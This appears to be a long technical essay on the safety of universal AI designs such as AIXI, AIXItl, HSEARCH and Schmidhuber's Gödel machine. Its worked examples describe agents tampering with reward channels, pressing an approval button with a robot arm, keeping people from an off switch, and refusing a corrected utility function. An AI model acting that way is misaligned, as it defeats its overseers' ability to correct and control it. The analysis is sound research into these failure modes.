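AIXI's estimate of its future reward under the policy it follows still converges to the true value, but its estimates for actions it never tries may stay wrong.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of an agent that stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to that step never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start has an expected value of 0.59, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, its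 probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another try then has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying the second action. If that action starts giving a reward of 1 at step 101, the agent gets half the reward it could have had from then on.

Extra exploration solves this problem. An agent called BayesExp explores whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a slowly falling threshold. An agent using Thompson sampling picks a possible world at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts optimally for that world for a while, and then picks again. Under suitable discounting, both agents approach optimal behaviour in every computable world, BayesExp on average over time and Thompson sampling in expectation. These guarantees hold for any universal prior.

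These optimality guarantees are weak where mistakes are permanent, because their standard is the best the agent could do from its present position. In a trap where every action gives zero reward, any action is optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds that an agent with such a guarantee has to explore traps, since one of them might contain a large reward.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter turn this into a theorem. They assume that nothing the agent can do in the real world leads to nearly maximal reward forever. If the agent's behaviour becomes optimal in every computable world, then any event that its history can register, such as its own destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or pass permanently out of its reach.

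The proof shows that the agent never stops trying every course of action. For each one, some computable world matches the agent's whole history and gives the maximum reward forever after one more try. An agent that stopped trying would fall far short of optimal in that world. If every try carries at least a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 tries is below 1%. The theorem also covers events that harm only people and not the agent.

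Given this result, Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring. They also propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of handing over control goes to zero. People have to trust the mentor not to explore recklessly. The prior still matters, because Mentee maximises expected reward under its own beliefs whenever the mentor is not in control. If it considered a flood improbable enough, it could open the valve at the water plant without asking the mentor.

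### Hypotheses that stop predicting

Another problem with a universal prior is that some of its programs eventually stop producing percepts, for instance because they enter an endless loop, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. Suppose AIXI gives two programs probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the second produces nothing after the next action. The probabilities of all possible percepts then add up to 0.8. The missing 0.2 is called the semimeasure loss, and someone has to decide how to interpret it.

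*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets semimeasure loss, the amount by which the agent's probabilities for the next percept sum to less than 1, as the probability that the agent dies and receives no more percepts. The paper proves that AIXI then behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. This zero comes from adding up rewards only while percepts arrive, not from the agent's beliefs.

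An agent cannot observe its own death, so its experience can lead it to underestimate danger. Suppose AIXI gives equal probability to a safe world and to one that is identical except for a 1/2 chance of death at each step. After surviving ten steps, it assigns odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the safe world, even if it is in the deadly one. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk of death on the course it actually takes goes to zero, whatever the true risk is. It may still believe that a cliff it has never approached would kill it.

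In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter propose treating the missing probability as ignorance instead. They know of no strong argument that it tends to coincide with a chance of death. A program that has stopped producing output may be a hypothesis that makes no further predictions. In that case, the agent's belief represents a set of probability distributions, each of which assigns the missing 0.2 to continuations of the history differently.

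The two readings require different utility functions. If the agent may die, the utility function must also score histories that end. If the agent is ignorant instead, the utility function only has to score endless histories, but the agent needs a rule for acting on a set of distributions rather than a single one.

Wyeth and Hutter generalise AIXI to cover both cases. They replace the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function of the history, so percepts no longer need to include rewards. Continuity means roughly that events in the distant future make little difference, and it ensures that an optimal policy exists. Without it, there may not be one. For example, suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t. Pressing one step later always gives more utility, but never pressing gives none.

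The ignorance reading uses the Choquet integral, which extends expected value to probabilities that do not add up to 1. If utility is never negative, its ordinary expected value is the area under the curve that gives, for each number b, the probability that utility is at least b. The Choquet integral is the same area calculated from the incomplete probabilities. For AIXI's beliefs, it equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, so the missing probability counts as leading to the worst possible continuation. If that continuation has a utility of 0.3, a missing probability of 0.2 contributes 0.06 to the integral.

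When the possible rewards include 0 and none are negative, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. The Choquet integral then gives the same values as standard AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

### The perilous environment

The difference between the readings matters in an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call perilous. A safe action pays 1. A risky action pays 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t counts for 2^−t, so these weights add up to 1. The safe action, taken forever, is worth

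1 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1.

With the risky action, the agent reaches the reward at step t with probability 2^−t, so its value is

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

AIXI chooses the safe action. Subtracting 3 from every reward changes the reward for the safe action to −2 and for the risky one to −1, while termination is still worth 0. The values of the two actions become −2 and −1/3, so AIXI chooses the risky action. Subtracting a constant from every reward normally leaves an agent's preferences unchanged, but here it changes them because the value of termination stays fixed at 0.

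AIXI switches to the risky action well before the rewards become negative. Subtracting c from each reward makes the safe action worth 1 − c and the risky one worth (2 − c)/3, which are equal at c = 1/2. With c = 0.75, the rewards are 0.25 and 1.25, and AIXI takes the risk.

Under the ignorance reading, subtracting a constant from every reward never changes the choice, because the rewards in the worst continuation fall by the same constant. The choice depends on which rewards the designer lists as possible. If only 1 and 2 are possible, the worst continuation is a reward of 1 forever, and the risky action is worth 4/3. Adding 0 to the list makes the worst continuation a reward of 0 forever and lowers the risky action's value to 2/3.

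| Meaning of the missing probability | Original values (safe, risky) | After subtracting 3 (safe, risky) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 1, 2/3 | −2, −1/3 | Safe, then risky |
| Ignorance, possible rewards 1 and 2 | 1, 4/3 | −2, −5/3 | Risky both times |
| Ignorance, possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 | 1, 2/3 | −2, −7/3 | Safe both times |

Martin and colleagues prove that, in the extreme case where all rewards are negative and some action leads to certain death, an agent that knows its environment takes that action. They suggest that this could serve as a tripwire, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself further. They add that such an agent would itself be a safety risk because it might, for example, destroy itself in a way that also destroys the building it is in.

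### What the prior and the zero point must encode

An optimal policy will be acceptable to people only if the prior roughly matches their own judgement about irreversible actions. At the water plant, if informed people would keep the valve shut, the prior must make a flood probable enough that the agent keeps it shut too. But the prior must not make disaster so probable for every untried action that the agent becomes dogmatic and never does anything new. The agent cannot learn from data which of the two hypotheses about the valve is right before it has to decide, because both make the same predictions until someone opens the valve.

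The transfer condition fails here even when reward equals intended value. Suppose informed people put the probability of a flood at 1/5 and AIXI puts it at 1/17. Opening the valve then raises the expected value from 0.80 to about 0.85 by AIXI's calculation, but lowers it to 0.72 by theirs.

The zero point has to encode how the end of the agent's operation compares with every way of continuing. A single number is too crude for this, since people may welcome a shutdown they ordered and dread a crash that leaves the plant unattended. Standard AIXI gives both the same value from that moment on. Wyeth and Hutter's general utility functions can score a history that ends in an ordered shutdown differently from one that ends in a crash, but somebody still has to supply the scores. *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, an online defence of the theory, treats choosing a utility function that fits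 human values as roughly equivalent to the alignment problem, which AIXI "modularizes" to some extent but does not solve.

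## AIXItl and programs that must prove their own value estimates

No computer can run AIXI exactly, even with a well-chosen prior and zero point. Genewein and colleagues call this limitation "the big crux". Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) proposed a computable substitute, which he later named AIXItl. It chooses among programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t computing steps per action.

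One could run all of these programs at every step and take the action of the best one. There are about 2^l of them, so this is slow but finite. Deciding which program is best is difficult because the ideal measure is expected reward under the universal prior, which no algorithm can compute. Hutter therefore has each program output both an action and an estimate of the total reward it will collect from then on. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. A program could get its action chosen by printing a huge number, so AIXItl admits only programs with a proof that their estimates are never too high.

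### Estimates that are never too high

Let w(k) be the estimate that program p outputs at step k. Let V(k, p) be the total reward to expect, under AIXI's belief, if p chooses every action from step k onwards. Hutter calls p a valid approximation if, at every step and after every possible history,

w(k) ≤ V(k, p).

A program can meet this condition by doing a partial sum. Suppose p has a list of two possible worlds, with weights of 1/4 and 1/8, and both match the history so far. It simulates its own future actions in each and finds that it would collect a total reward of 2 in one and 4 in the other. Its estimate is

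1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 4 = 1.

Worlds missing from the list could only add to this total, so the estimate cannot be too high. The proof only has to show that p computes the sum correctly. With longer lists and more time, such programs can get as close as one likes to the highest achievable value.

The argument requires that rewards are never negative. Otherwise a world left out of the partial sum could lower the total, and the partial sum might overestimate it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* points out that the standard value function cannot in general be approximated from below when rewards can be negative. The zero point of the reward scale therefore affects which estimates a program can prove, as well as how the agent treats its own end.

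AIXItl does all its proof-checking before its first action. It generates every string of L bits, checks whether each one proves that some program is a valid approximation, and keeps the proven programs that are short enough. Then, before each action, it runs every program it kept for up to t computing steps and assigns an estimate of 0 to any that has not finished.

### Cost and optimality

Hutter's 2000 paper gives a set-up time on the order of L × 2^L and a time per action on the order of t × 2^l. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* raises the set-up time to L² × 2^L, because checking one proof takes about L² steps. With l = 20 and t = 1,000, each action takes about a billion computing steps. Even if L is only 100, the set-up must check about 10^30 strings, which would take 40,000 years at a billion billion strings per second. Useful proofs would be far longer, since each must contain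 the program it is about.

Hutter proves that AIXItl is at least as good as any program that meets the length and time limits and has a short enough proof. "At least as good" refers to the programs' value estimates, not their expected rewards. If the winning program has an estimate of 0.55, its expected reward is at least 0.55, but a losing program with an estimate of 0.50 might have an expected reward of 0.90.

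Each program also estimates its value as if it will choose every later action, but AIXItl can switch programs at any step. For example, a program might take a pump apart for a ten-step repair and then, halfway through, fail to finish its calculations in time. Its estimate drops to 0, and AIXItl switches to another program while the pump is still in pieces. Hutter acknowledges this problem and compares it to continuing another player's game of chess.

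### What the proof takes for granted

V(k, p) is a purely mathematical quantity that depends on the prior, the possible rewards and the number of steps remaining, but not on which world is real. AIXItl therefore needs no axioms about wiring or chargers, and changes to the wiring cannot make its axioms false. All its errors about the physical world come from the prior. At the water plant, for example, a program that opens the valve may correctly output an estimate of 0.84, even though informed people, who assign a higher probability to a flood than AIXI does, value the action at only 0.72.

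The axioms about computation still have to be true. Suppose they are consistent but include the false statement that ordinary arithmetic contains a contradiction. One possible world runs a program that searches for this contradiction and, after finding it, gives a reward of 1 forever. The program never gives any reward, but the axioms prove that it will, so a candidate program can count these rewards in its estimate and still pass the check.

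The proof also takes the reward channel for granted. Suppose AIXItl controls the water plant and has three candidate programs. All figures below are average rewards per step, from 0 to 1.

- Program A follows a simple rule for adjusting the pumps. It can cheaply simulate its own future, so its estimate has a short proof.
- Program B plans maintenance months ahead and runs the plant better. Planning takes up nearly all of its t computing steps, which leaves no time to simulate its future decisions. It bases its estimate on the records of similar plants. The estimate is never too high, but no proof of L bits shows this.
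- Program C takes over the computer that records the reward and sets the reward to 1. After that, it only has to repeat one action, so its future is easy to simulate and its estimate has a short proof.

| Program | Expected reward | Estimate | Short proof? | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.55 | Yes | 0.60 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.75 | No | 0.80 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.90 | Yes | 0.05 |

AIXItl discards B during set-up and then follows C, because C's estimate of 0.90 is higher than A's 0.55. The proof about C is correct, since C obtains at least the reward it estimates. Choosing C over A raises expected reward by 0.35 and lowers intended value by 0.55.

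With a larger L, B might qualify, but AIXItl would still follow C. If the operators instead sealed the reward channel so well that C's estimate fell below 0.55, AIXItl would follow A, and the plant would run worse than under B. The example also suggests that requiring a proof can favour reward tampering, because a high estimate is easier to prove for a program that makes its future rewards simple and predictable.

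### Good programs without proofs

Hutter concedes that some programs may produce good actions quickly but need far too long to justify them. He doubts that good actions beyond a certain level of complexity come without some kind of justification, but he accepts that this justification may not translate into an estimate of expected reward. Other programs may be valid approximations whose validity has only very long proofs, or none.

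Some losses of this kind are unavoidable. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no gate that always halts can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Their argument also works for estimates. Suppose a program runs the gate on itself, then outputs an estimate that is too high if accepted and 0 if rejected. Either decision is a mistake, because an estimate of 0 is never too high. AIXItl's gate always halts, so if its axioms are sound, it must reject some valid programs.

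It can even reject all of them. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike slightly changes the reference machine. At step k, the new machine first spends k computing steps looking for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard axiom system for the whole numbers. If it finds one, it outputs an estimate of 2, which is too high because V cannot exceed 1. Otherwise, it runs the program as usual.

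If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, and the new machine always gives the same outputs as the old one. But a proof that some program's estimates are never too high would also prove that the search never succeeds, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If AIXItl uses Peano arithmetic for its proofs, its list of programs is therefore empty for every choice of t, l and L, and it never acts. A stronger axiom system would avoid this problem, but one can build a machine that causes the same problem for any system that cannot prove its own consistency.

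Hutter expected AIXItl's behaviour to approach AIXI's as all three limits grow. Leike's example shows that this also depends on the proof system. Leike considers AIXItl "needlessly complicated" and prefers an algorithm that keeps improving its approximation of AIXI's values. Given enough time, the algorithm's actions come within any chosen ε of optimal, though nobody can tell when this has happened. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) gives such a result for agents with a finite lifetime. Stopping the algorithm after a fixed time gives a computable agent that needs no proofs. This agent would not discard program B for lack of a proof, but it gets its values from the same prior and reward channel, so it would still prefer C if it had time to evaluate both.

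*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) removes AIXItl's fixed limits on program length and running time. It describes possible worlds in programming languages whose programs always halt. The agent can then consider a wider range of worlds, but its goal doesn't change.

### HSEARCH

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, applied proof search to a simpler task. The algorithm, which Schmidhuber calls HSEARCH, starts with a program or formal specification for some function and an input x. It has to compute the function's value at x as fast as possible, and it divides its time among three processes:

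- One process, with 10% of the time, goes through all proofs in order of length. It looks for programs that provably compute the same function within a provable time bound.
- Another, also with 10%, works out what those time bounds are for the input x.
- The third, with 80%, runs the program with the lowest bound found so far. It allows 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching whenever a program with a lower bound turns up.

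If program p provably computes the function within time t(x), HSEARCH takes at most

5 × t(x) + d × (time needed to compute t(x)) + c.

The constants d and c depend on p but not on x. For large inputs, HSEARCH is therefore only about five times slower than the fastest program with a suitable proof, as long as the time bound is quick to compute. HSEARCH avoids AIXItl's factor of 2^l, but Hutter's formula gives a c of roughly 10^36 steps for a proof of only 100 bits. If HSEARCH replaces a program that takes n³ steps with one that takes n², it saves time only when n is above about 10^12.

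HSEARCH needs no estimates of reward, because the programs it runs all provably give the same answer and differ only in speed. The specification takes the place of the utility function. Hutter says his theorem "does not help at all" for poorly specified problems.

Hutter also reports an observation by the computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas. People can see that HSEARCH gives correct answers if its axioms are sound, but HSEARCH's own proof system cannot prove that it does. An inconsistent system would prove that any program computes the required function, including programs that give wrong answers. A proof within the system that HSEARCH is correct would therefore also prove that the system is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem the system cannot prove this if it is consistent.

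### A fixed prover or one open to revision

Neither AIXItl nor HSEARCH ever changes its prover, so people have to judge only once whether the axioms are true and whether the proof checker applies the rules correctly. This avoids the assumption that each new prover is as reliable as the last, but it requires the original axioms, limits and search method to be good enough for the agent's whole life. AIXItl will never accept program B if B's proof needs one more axiom, or one more bit than L allows, however well B would have run the plant. Nothing in the world may tamper with the computer that runs the prover, either.

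Schmidhuber objects that a fixed prover can never remove its own delays, which he says typically slow it by factors far above 10^1000. He describes an environment in which an agent earns the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever. A short proof might show that the agent should stop its set-up and start pressing, but AIXItl must first check every string of L bits.

A prover that can rewrite itself, as in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, doesn't need its designer to choose an efficient search at the start. But it adds the assumption that everything the old prover proves about its replacement is true, and an error in one rewrite can affect every later one. Either kind of prover could accept program C, because the proof of C's estimate contains no error.

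## The Gödel machine and its axioms

A prover that may rewrite itself needs axioms about its own code and a rule for acting on what it proves, and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has both. The machine runs once on an ordinary computer for T cycles, where T may be unknown. Its state s is the string of bits in storage, which includes the software, the latest input, the latest output and a clock. The environment has its own state, Env.

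The initial software has two parts, a solver and a proof searcher. The solver deals with the environment and can be any program, such as a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm or even AIXItl. Nobody has to prove that it is good. The proof searcher runs alongside it and looks for a rewrite and a proof that the rewrite is worth making. *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview with a member of Schmidhuber's group, adds a third part, a scheduler that divides computing time between the other two. The searcher can rewrite all three parts, including itself.

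The usual goal is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here r(t) is the reward that arrives with the input at cycle t. E_μ is the expected value under a probability distribution μ, which may be unknown but belongs to a set M of distributions that the designer considers possible. The designer can replace this formula with another, such as reward per unit of time or reward in the worst case. *2006* (2007), a survey by Schmidhuber, describes the goal as an "arbitrary user-defined utility function", and *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) uses a different objective in the same machine.

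### Six kinds of axiom

The searcher's proofs start from six kinds of axiom, which the designer writes into the initial software.

Hardware axioms state how each instruction changes the machine's state from one cycle to the next. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the instruction pointer, the number that marks a processor's next instruction, goes up by one each cycle unless it has reached its maximum or another bit triggers a jump. A proof can concern human benefit only if these axioms match the physical computer, including its faults and its off switch. If they leave out the switch, the machine's proofs apply only to a computer that nobody can stop. If they include it, a rewrite that keeps people away from the switch can count as an improvement, because the utility function above increases with a longer life.

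Reward axioms assign numbers to events in the machine's state. They set penalties for computing and for output actions, and values for certain inputs, such as the signal that a robot has bumped into something. But people mostly care about events outside the machine. To reflect this, the axioms would have to reward an input only when it arrives because people are better off, and an axiom about bits in storage cannot express that condition by itself.

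Environment axioms restrict how the environment may respond to the machine's outputs. They have to cover the people the machine affects and how those people would react. Even then, an injury that never changes an input has no effect on utility under the formula above. The design also allows u to depend on Env directly. A designer could define utility as the number of cured patients in Env, but would then have to define a patient and a cure in terms of the environment's formal state.

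The uncertainty axioms are the standard axioms of arithmetic, calculus, probability and statistics, with rules for handling strings of bits. They let the searcher prove, for example, that if certain bits appear now, a particular input will follow within 15,597 cycles with probability above 99.8%. This mathematics is the same for any goal, but it needs probabilities to start from. For a proof to be about human benefit, the probabilities of rare disasters must be about right, and the same requirement applies to AIXI's prior.

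The initial-state axioms describe the contents of storage at the first cycle, including the software itself. This is not circular because a program can print its own text. The axioms must match the code that is running. If a technician writes the axioms and then patches the code, the searcher's proofs will be about the old program.

Utility axioms state the overall goal, u. They have to encode intended value itself, or a substitute that meets the transfer condition.

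### From a proof to a rewrite

The searcher tests proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs. A short technique can write a long proof, so this can be much faster than going through all proofs in order of length, as AIXItl does. Six special instructions are available to a technique:

- get-axiom adds an axiom to the current proof.
- apply-rule derives a new theorem from two earlier ones.
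- delete-theorem removes a theorem to free storage.
- set-switchprog selects a candidate rewrite, a program that Schmidhuber calls switchprog.
- state2theorem reads part of the machine's current state and adds it to the proof as a theorem.
- check tests whether the last theorem justifies running switchprog.

No other instruction can change the proof, so every line follows from the axioms and the recorded observations. The check instruction accepts only a target theorem, which has this form:

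u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The switchbit decides whether switchprog runs. The symbol ⊕ means "with this bit set as follows", so both sides describe the same machine in the same world at time t₁, except for that bit. The left side is the utility of running switchprog, and the right side is the utility of continuing with the present software.

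The time t₁ must lie in the future because checking a proof takes time. If enough time remains, check sets the switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to switchprog. In *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, Schmidhuber (2009) specifies that switchprog may then rewrite everything except the parts the hardware reserves, such as the clock and the input.

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) reported that nobody had yet implemented a Gödel machine, though Steunebrink was working on one. His system could stop to inspect itself about 50 million times per second on a desktop computer, but he was still encoding a description of how the system runs in a program for the system itself to run.

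### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber's main theorem assumes a utility function that can be written formally and a consistent set of axioms. It states that whenever the machine runs a switchprog because it has proved a target theorem, running that switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce another one later.

The proof is short. If the switchbit stays at 0, the searcher keeps running and may find a better switchprog, so the right side of the target theorem already includes the value of every rewrite the present software might find later. If waiting were worth more than switching now, the target theorem would be false, and Schmidhuber argues that a consistent system could not prove it.

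The machine passes up an improvement if continuing to search has a higher expected reward. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected total reward from 300 to 400, but the searcher would soon find another that would raise it to 500. Continuing to search then has an expected reward of nearly 500, so the target theorem for the first rewrite is false, unless that rewrite would still let the searcher find the second.

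"Global" is relative to the initial searcher, so a program worth 900 that the searcher would never reach makes no difference to the comparison.

The left side of the target theorem also covers everything the new software will do, including its own later rewrites. This is Schmidhuber's answer to the worry that a good first change might lead to a destructive second one, and he repeats it in a lecture, Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*. A separate difficulty is whether the machine can prove this about a successor that also relies on proofs.

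A proof only has to show which utility is higher, not calculate either one. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the time it takes to install the faster version. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed target theorem with ≥ in place of >, which lets the machine make any change that provably does not lower u. This protects people less, because a rewrite that leaves u unchanged may still lower intended value, by up to 2ε if the transfer condition holds and without limit if it does not.

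### Which proof comes first

The initial searcher, which Schmidhuber calls Bias-Optimal Proof Search, gives each proof technique w a probability P(w). In a language with K instructions, a technique of length l might have probability K^−l. In phase i of the search, every technique with a probability of at least 2^−i runs for up to 2^i × P(w) steps. If a technique does not finish, it gets twice as long in the next phase.

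Suppose the language has 10 instructions and two techniques lead to target theorems. Technique A has 6 instructions and needs 1,000 steps to prove that the machine should take over its reward input. Technique B has 8 instructions and needs 100 steps to prove that a better maintenance schedule is worth adopting. A finishes in phase 30, the first phase i in which 2^i reaches 10^9, and B finishes in phase 34, the first in which 2^i reaches 10^10.

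Now suppose the designer adds one instruction to the language that replaces three of B's instructions. B shrinks to 6 instructions, the same length as A, and each has a probability of 11^−6, or about one in 1.8 million. B now finishes in phase 28 and A in phase 31. Phase i takes up to 2^i steps, so the search may take about eight times as long to reach A as to reach B. If the machine's life ends between those two points, it never finds the takeover.

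The bias decides which rewrite the machine finds first, even though the designer has changed no axiom and no part of the utility function. It also affects which target theorems are true. If the search is about to find A, waiting is valuable, so B's rewrite may count as an improvement only if it leaves the search running.

Schmidhuber proves that this search has the best possible order of complexity. If some technique needs f(k) steps for a proof of difficulty k, the search needs at most a constant multiple of f(k). That constant is proportional to 1/P(w), which is 100 million for B in the original language. He ends the paper by asking which theorems a designer should add as axioms to give the machine a good start.

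The first success can also influence later ones. If a rewrite leaves the searcher in place, an extended version of the search spends half its time on techniques that begin with the last successful one. A machine whose first success was a proof about taking over its reward input would then spend half its search time on extensions of that proof.

### Two bits of approval

Schmidhuber's sample reward axiom concerns two bits of storage, which he assumes only external inputs can change. Whenever they read "11", the total reward goes up by 3. Suppose a designer connects them to a button that a person presses to show approval. The machine gets one input per step, 1,000 steps remain, and its present policy earns approval one step in ten. A rewrite would spend 50 steps moving a robot arm to the button and then hold it down. If the searcher would find nothing else, the two options are worth

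carrying on: 1,000 × 1/10 × 3 = 300

rewriting: (1,000 − 50) × 3 = 2,850

The target theorem for this rewrite is true, and it has a valid proof that doesn't refer to any person. The proof needs an environment axiom that a pressed button sends "11", the reward axiom, some facts about the arm and the software, and arithmetic.

Schmidhuber's assumption about the two bits also holds, because the machine never writes to them. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) similarly describes the reward stream as something the program "cannot rewrite". This restriction stops the software from changing the bits, but it doesn't prevent the arm from interfering with the button.

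The takeover does not have to be quick. It pays as long as it takes fewer than 900 steps.

If the searcher might find something better, the proof must also show that waiting for it is no better than rewriting now. Each step of delay loses 2.7 on average, because the machine gives up a guaranteed 3 and gets 0.3 from honest work. Suppose the searcher would find a 20-step takeover within the next 33 steps, and the 50-step rewrite would abandon the search. Waiting is then worth slightly more than the 2,850 from rewriting now, so the machine waits. The Global Optimality Theorem applies to takeovers as well as useful work, so here the machine chooses the faster takeover.

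A designer could try to prevent this with reward axioms that penalize the machine's own outputs independently of the button. A penalty of 3,000 for the command that presses the button lowers the value of the takeover to −150. Such penalties deter the machine from every route the designer has listed, but not from an unlisted one, such as asking a visitor to press the button.

The designer could instead add an environment axiom stating that "11" arrives only when the person approves. If other axioms imply that the arm can press the button, the system will then prove the false statement that pressing it makes the person approve, and the takeover will still be worth 2,850.

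### Consistent axioms and false conclusions

The Global Optimality Theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. Zhang and colleagues, who prove that a class of self-inspecting programs is equivalent to Gödel machines, write that consistency "turns the proof into a true utility comparison".

This is correct in one special case. Suppose the axioms describe a finite life in a completely predictable world, so that the system can calculate both utilities in finitely many steps. If the target theorem were false in that world, the system could prove the opposite inequality, so a consistent system could not also prove the target theorem. In general, though, a system may be unable to disprove a false target theorem and can then prove it without contradicting itself, so the optimality theorem requires soundness, not just consistency.

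Even in the special case, the comparison holds only for the world the axioms describe. Suppose the arm cannot reach the button and the machine considers an honest rewrite. The machine earns nothing during the 300 steps it takes to install the rewrite, then earns approval on one step in five instead of one in ten. An environment axiom states that the person will stay at the button for all 1,000 steps, but the person actually leaves after step 400.

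| Option | Total reward if the person stays | Total reward if the person leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 700 × 0.6 = 420 | 100 × 0.6 = 60 |
| Carry on | 1,000 × 0.3 = 300 | 400 × 0.3 = 120 |

The machine proves that the rewrite is better by 120, carries it out, and ends up with half of what it would have earned without it. The axioms are consistent and the proof is valid, as with the robot's rewired charger.

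A false axiom can do more damage once evidence against it arrives. Suppose a deterministic axiom predicts that the input at step 410 will be "11", but the machine reads "00". The state2theorem instruction can add this observation to the proof. The system can now prove a statement C, that the input was "11", and also prove that C is false. Any other statement B follows in two steps:

C is true, so C or B is true.

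C is false, so B is true.

Logicians call this explosion. B can be the target theorem for any switchprog, including one that erases the machine's software. The opposite inequality is also provable, but check tests only for a target theorem. Every candidate program therefore qualifies, and the machine runs whichever one its searcher reaches first. This does not refute the Global Optimality Theorem, which assumes that the axioms are consistent.

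A stray particle that flips a stored bit can contradict a deterministic hardware axiom in the same way. Schmidhuber does guard against false observations. The state2theorem instruction first checks that the bits will not change while it reads them, and it dates the theorem accordingly. In his example, a technique calls the instruction at cycle 7,770,000 and gets a theorem about cycle 7,775,555. This check does not help if the observation is correct and the axiom is false.

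### Probability, observation and the limits of proof

Schmidhuber answers doubts about proofs in an uncertain world by making the axioms probabilistic. A prediction with a probability below 1 does not contradict an observation that goes against it, so the system can remain consistent. This works as long as the axioms give a nonzero probability to whatever actually happens. If they give an event a probability of zero, ordinary conditional probabilities are undefined once it occurs.

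Probabilistic axioms can still be false. Let q be the probability that the person leaves after step 400. The expected total reward is 420 − 360q with the rewrite and 300 − 180q without it, so the rewrite is better only if q is below 2/3. If the axioms set q at 0.01 and the real value is 0.9, the machine proves that it should rewrite and loses 42 in expectation. If they set q at 0.5 and the real value is 0.3, the axioms are wrong but the machine still makes the right decision. The designer does not need exact probabilities, but they must be on the correct side of every threshold that changes a decision.

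Schmidhuber suggests that the most realistic version would treat the hardware as probabilistic too, since any physical computer makes errors. No theorem would then be certain. If each step of a 1,000-step proof has an independent 0.1% chance of error, the whole proof has only a 37% chance of being error-free. The designer would have to decide how probable a target theorem must be before the machine acts on it.

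Another reply is that the machine can learn from what it observes. Through state2theorem, it can use the observed contents of storage directly instead of deriving its current state from the initial one. After 100 inputs of "00", a machine with suitable probabilistic axioms could conclude that the person has probably left.

The machine can observe only its own storage. It can record "11" but not approval, so it needs an environment axiom to infer approval from "11". Steunebrink later told the Future of Life Institute that "we cannot accurately describe the environment in all its complexity", so a proof may not apply in circumstances that the machine's designer did not foresee.

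Some real improvements have no proof, so even a Gödel machine with unlimited computing power must ignore them. Schmidhuber says of these improvements that "humans cannot do much either". He argues that Rice's theorem, which limits the properties of programs an algorithm can decide, doesn't leave only trivial improvements provable, because the theorem concerns infinite domains and a machine with a limited lifetime faces a limited number of events.

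That is fair if no acceptable axioms would settle the matter. But an improvement that is unprovable from one set of axioms may be provable from a stronger set, and people can adopt a new axiom without deriving it from the old ones. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) builds on this possibility by having a system construct a stronger successor when it cannot decide a statement. The successor will have undecidable statements of its own.

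People also act on evidence that falls short of proof, as an engineer may when installing a new pump because it did well in trials. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof for each rewrite with a statistical certificate of improvement, which they acknowledge is a weaker guarantee. Tolerating errors does not remove the limit altogether. Moser and colleagues prove that no gate that flips coins and always halts can judge every possible rewrite, even if it may be wrong up to a third of the time. Simulating all its coin flips and taking the more likely answer would turn it into a gate that never errs, which cannot exist.

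### Rewriting the goal and becoming dumb

The utility function and the axioms are stored as text, so the machine can rewrite them too. Schmidhuber argues that it would not adopt a "bogus" utility function that gives huge rewards for nothing, because it can change its utility function only after proving that the change is better by the present one. For example, it could not switch to a function that awards a million points per step for idleness, because idleness earns no reward under the present function.

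The rule protects a bad utility function just as well as a good one. Suppose the designer discovers the problem with the approval button and writes a corrected function, under which the machine would leave the button alone and earn approval as before. Adopting the correction would lower the total under the current function from 2,850 to 300, so the machine will not adopt it and has a reason to prevent people from installing it.

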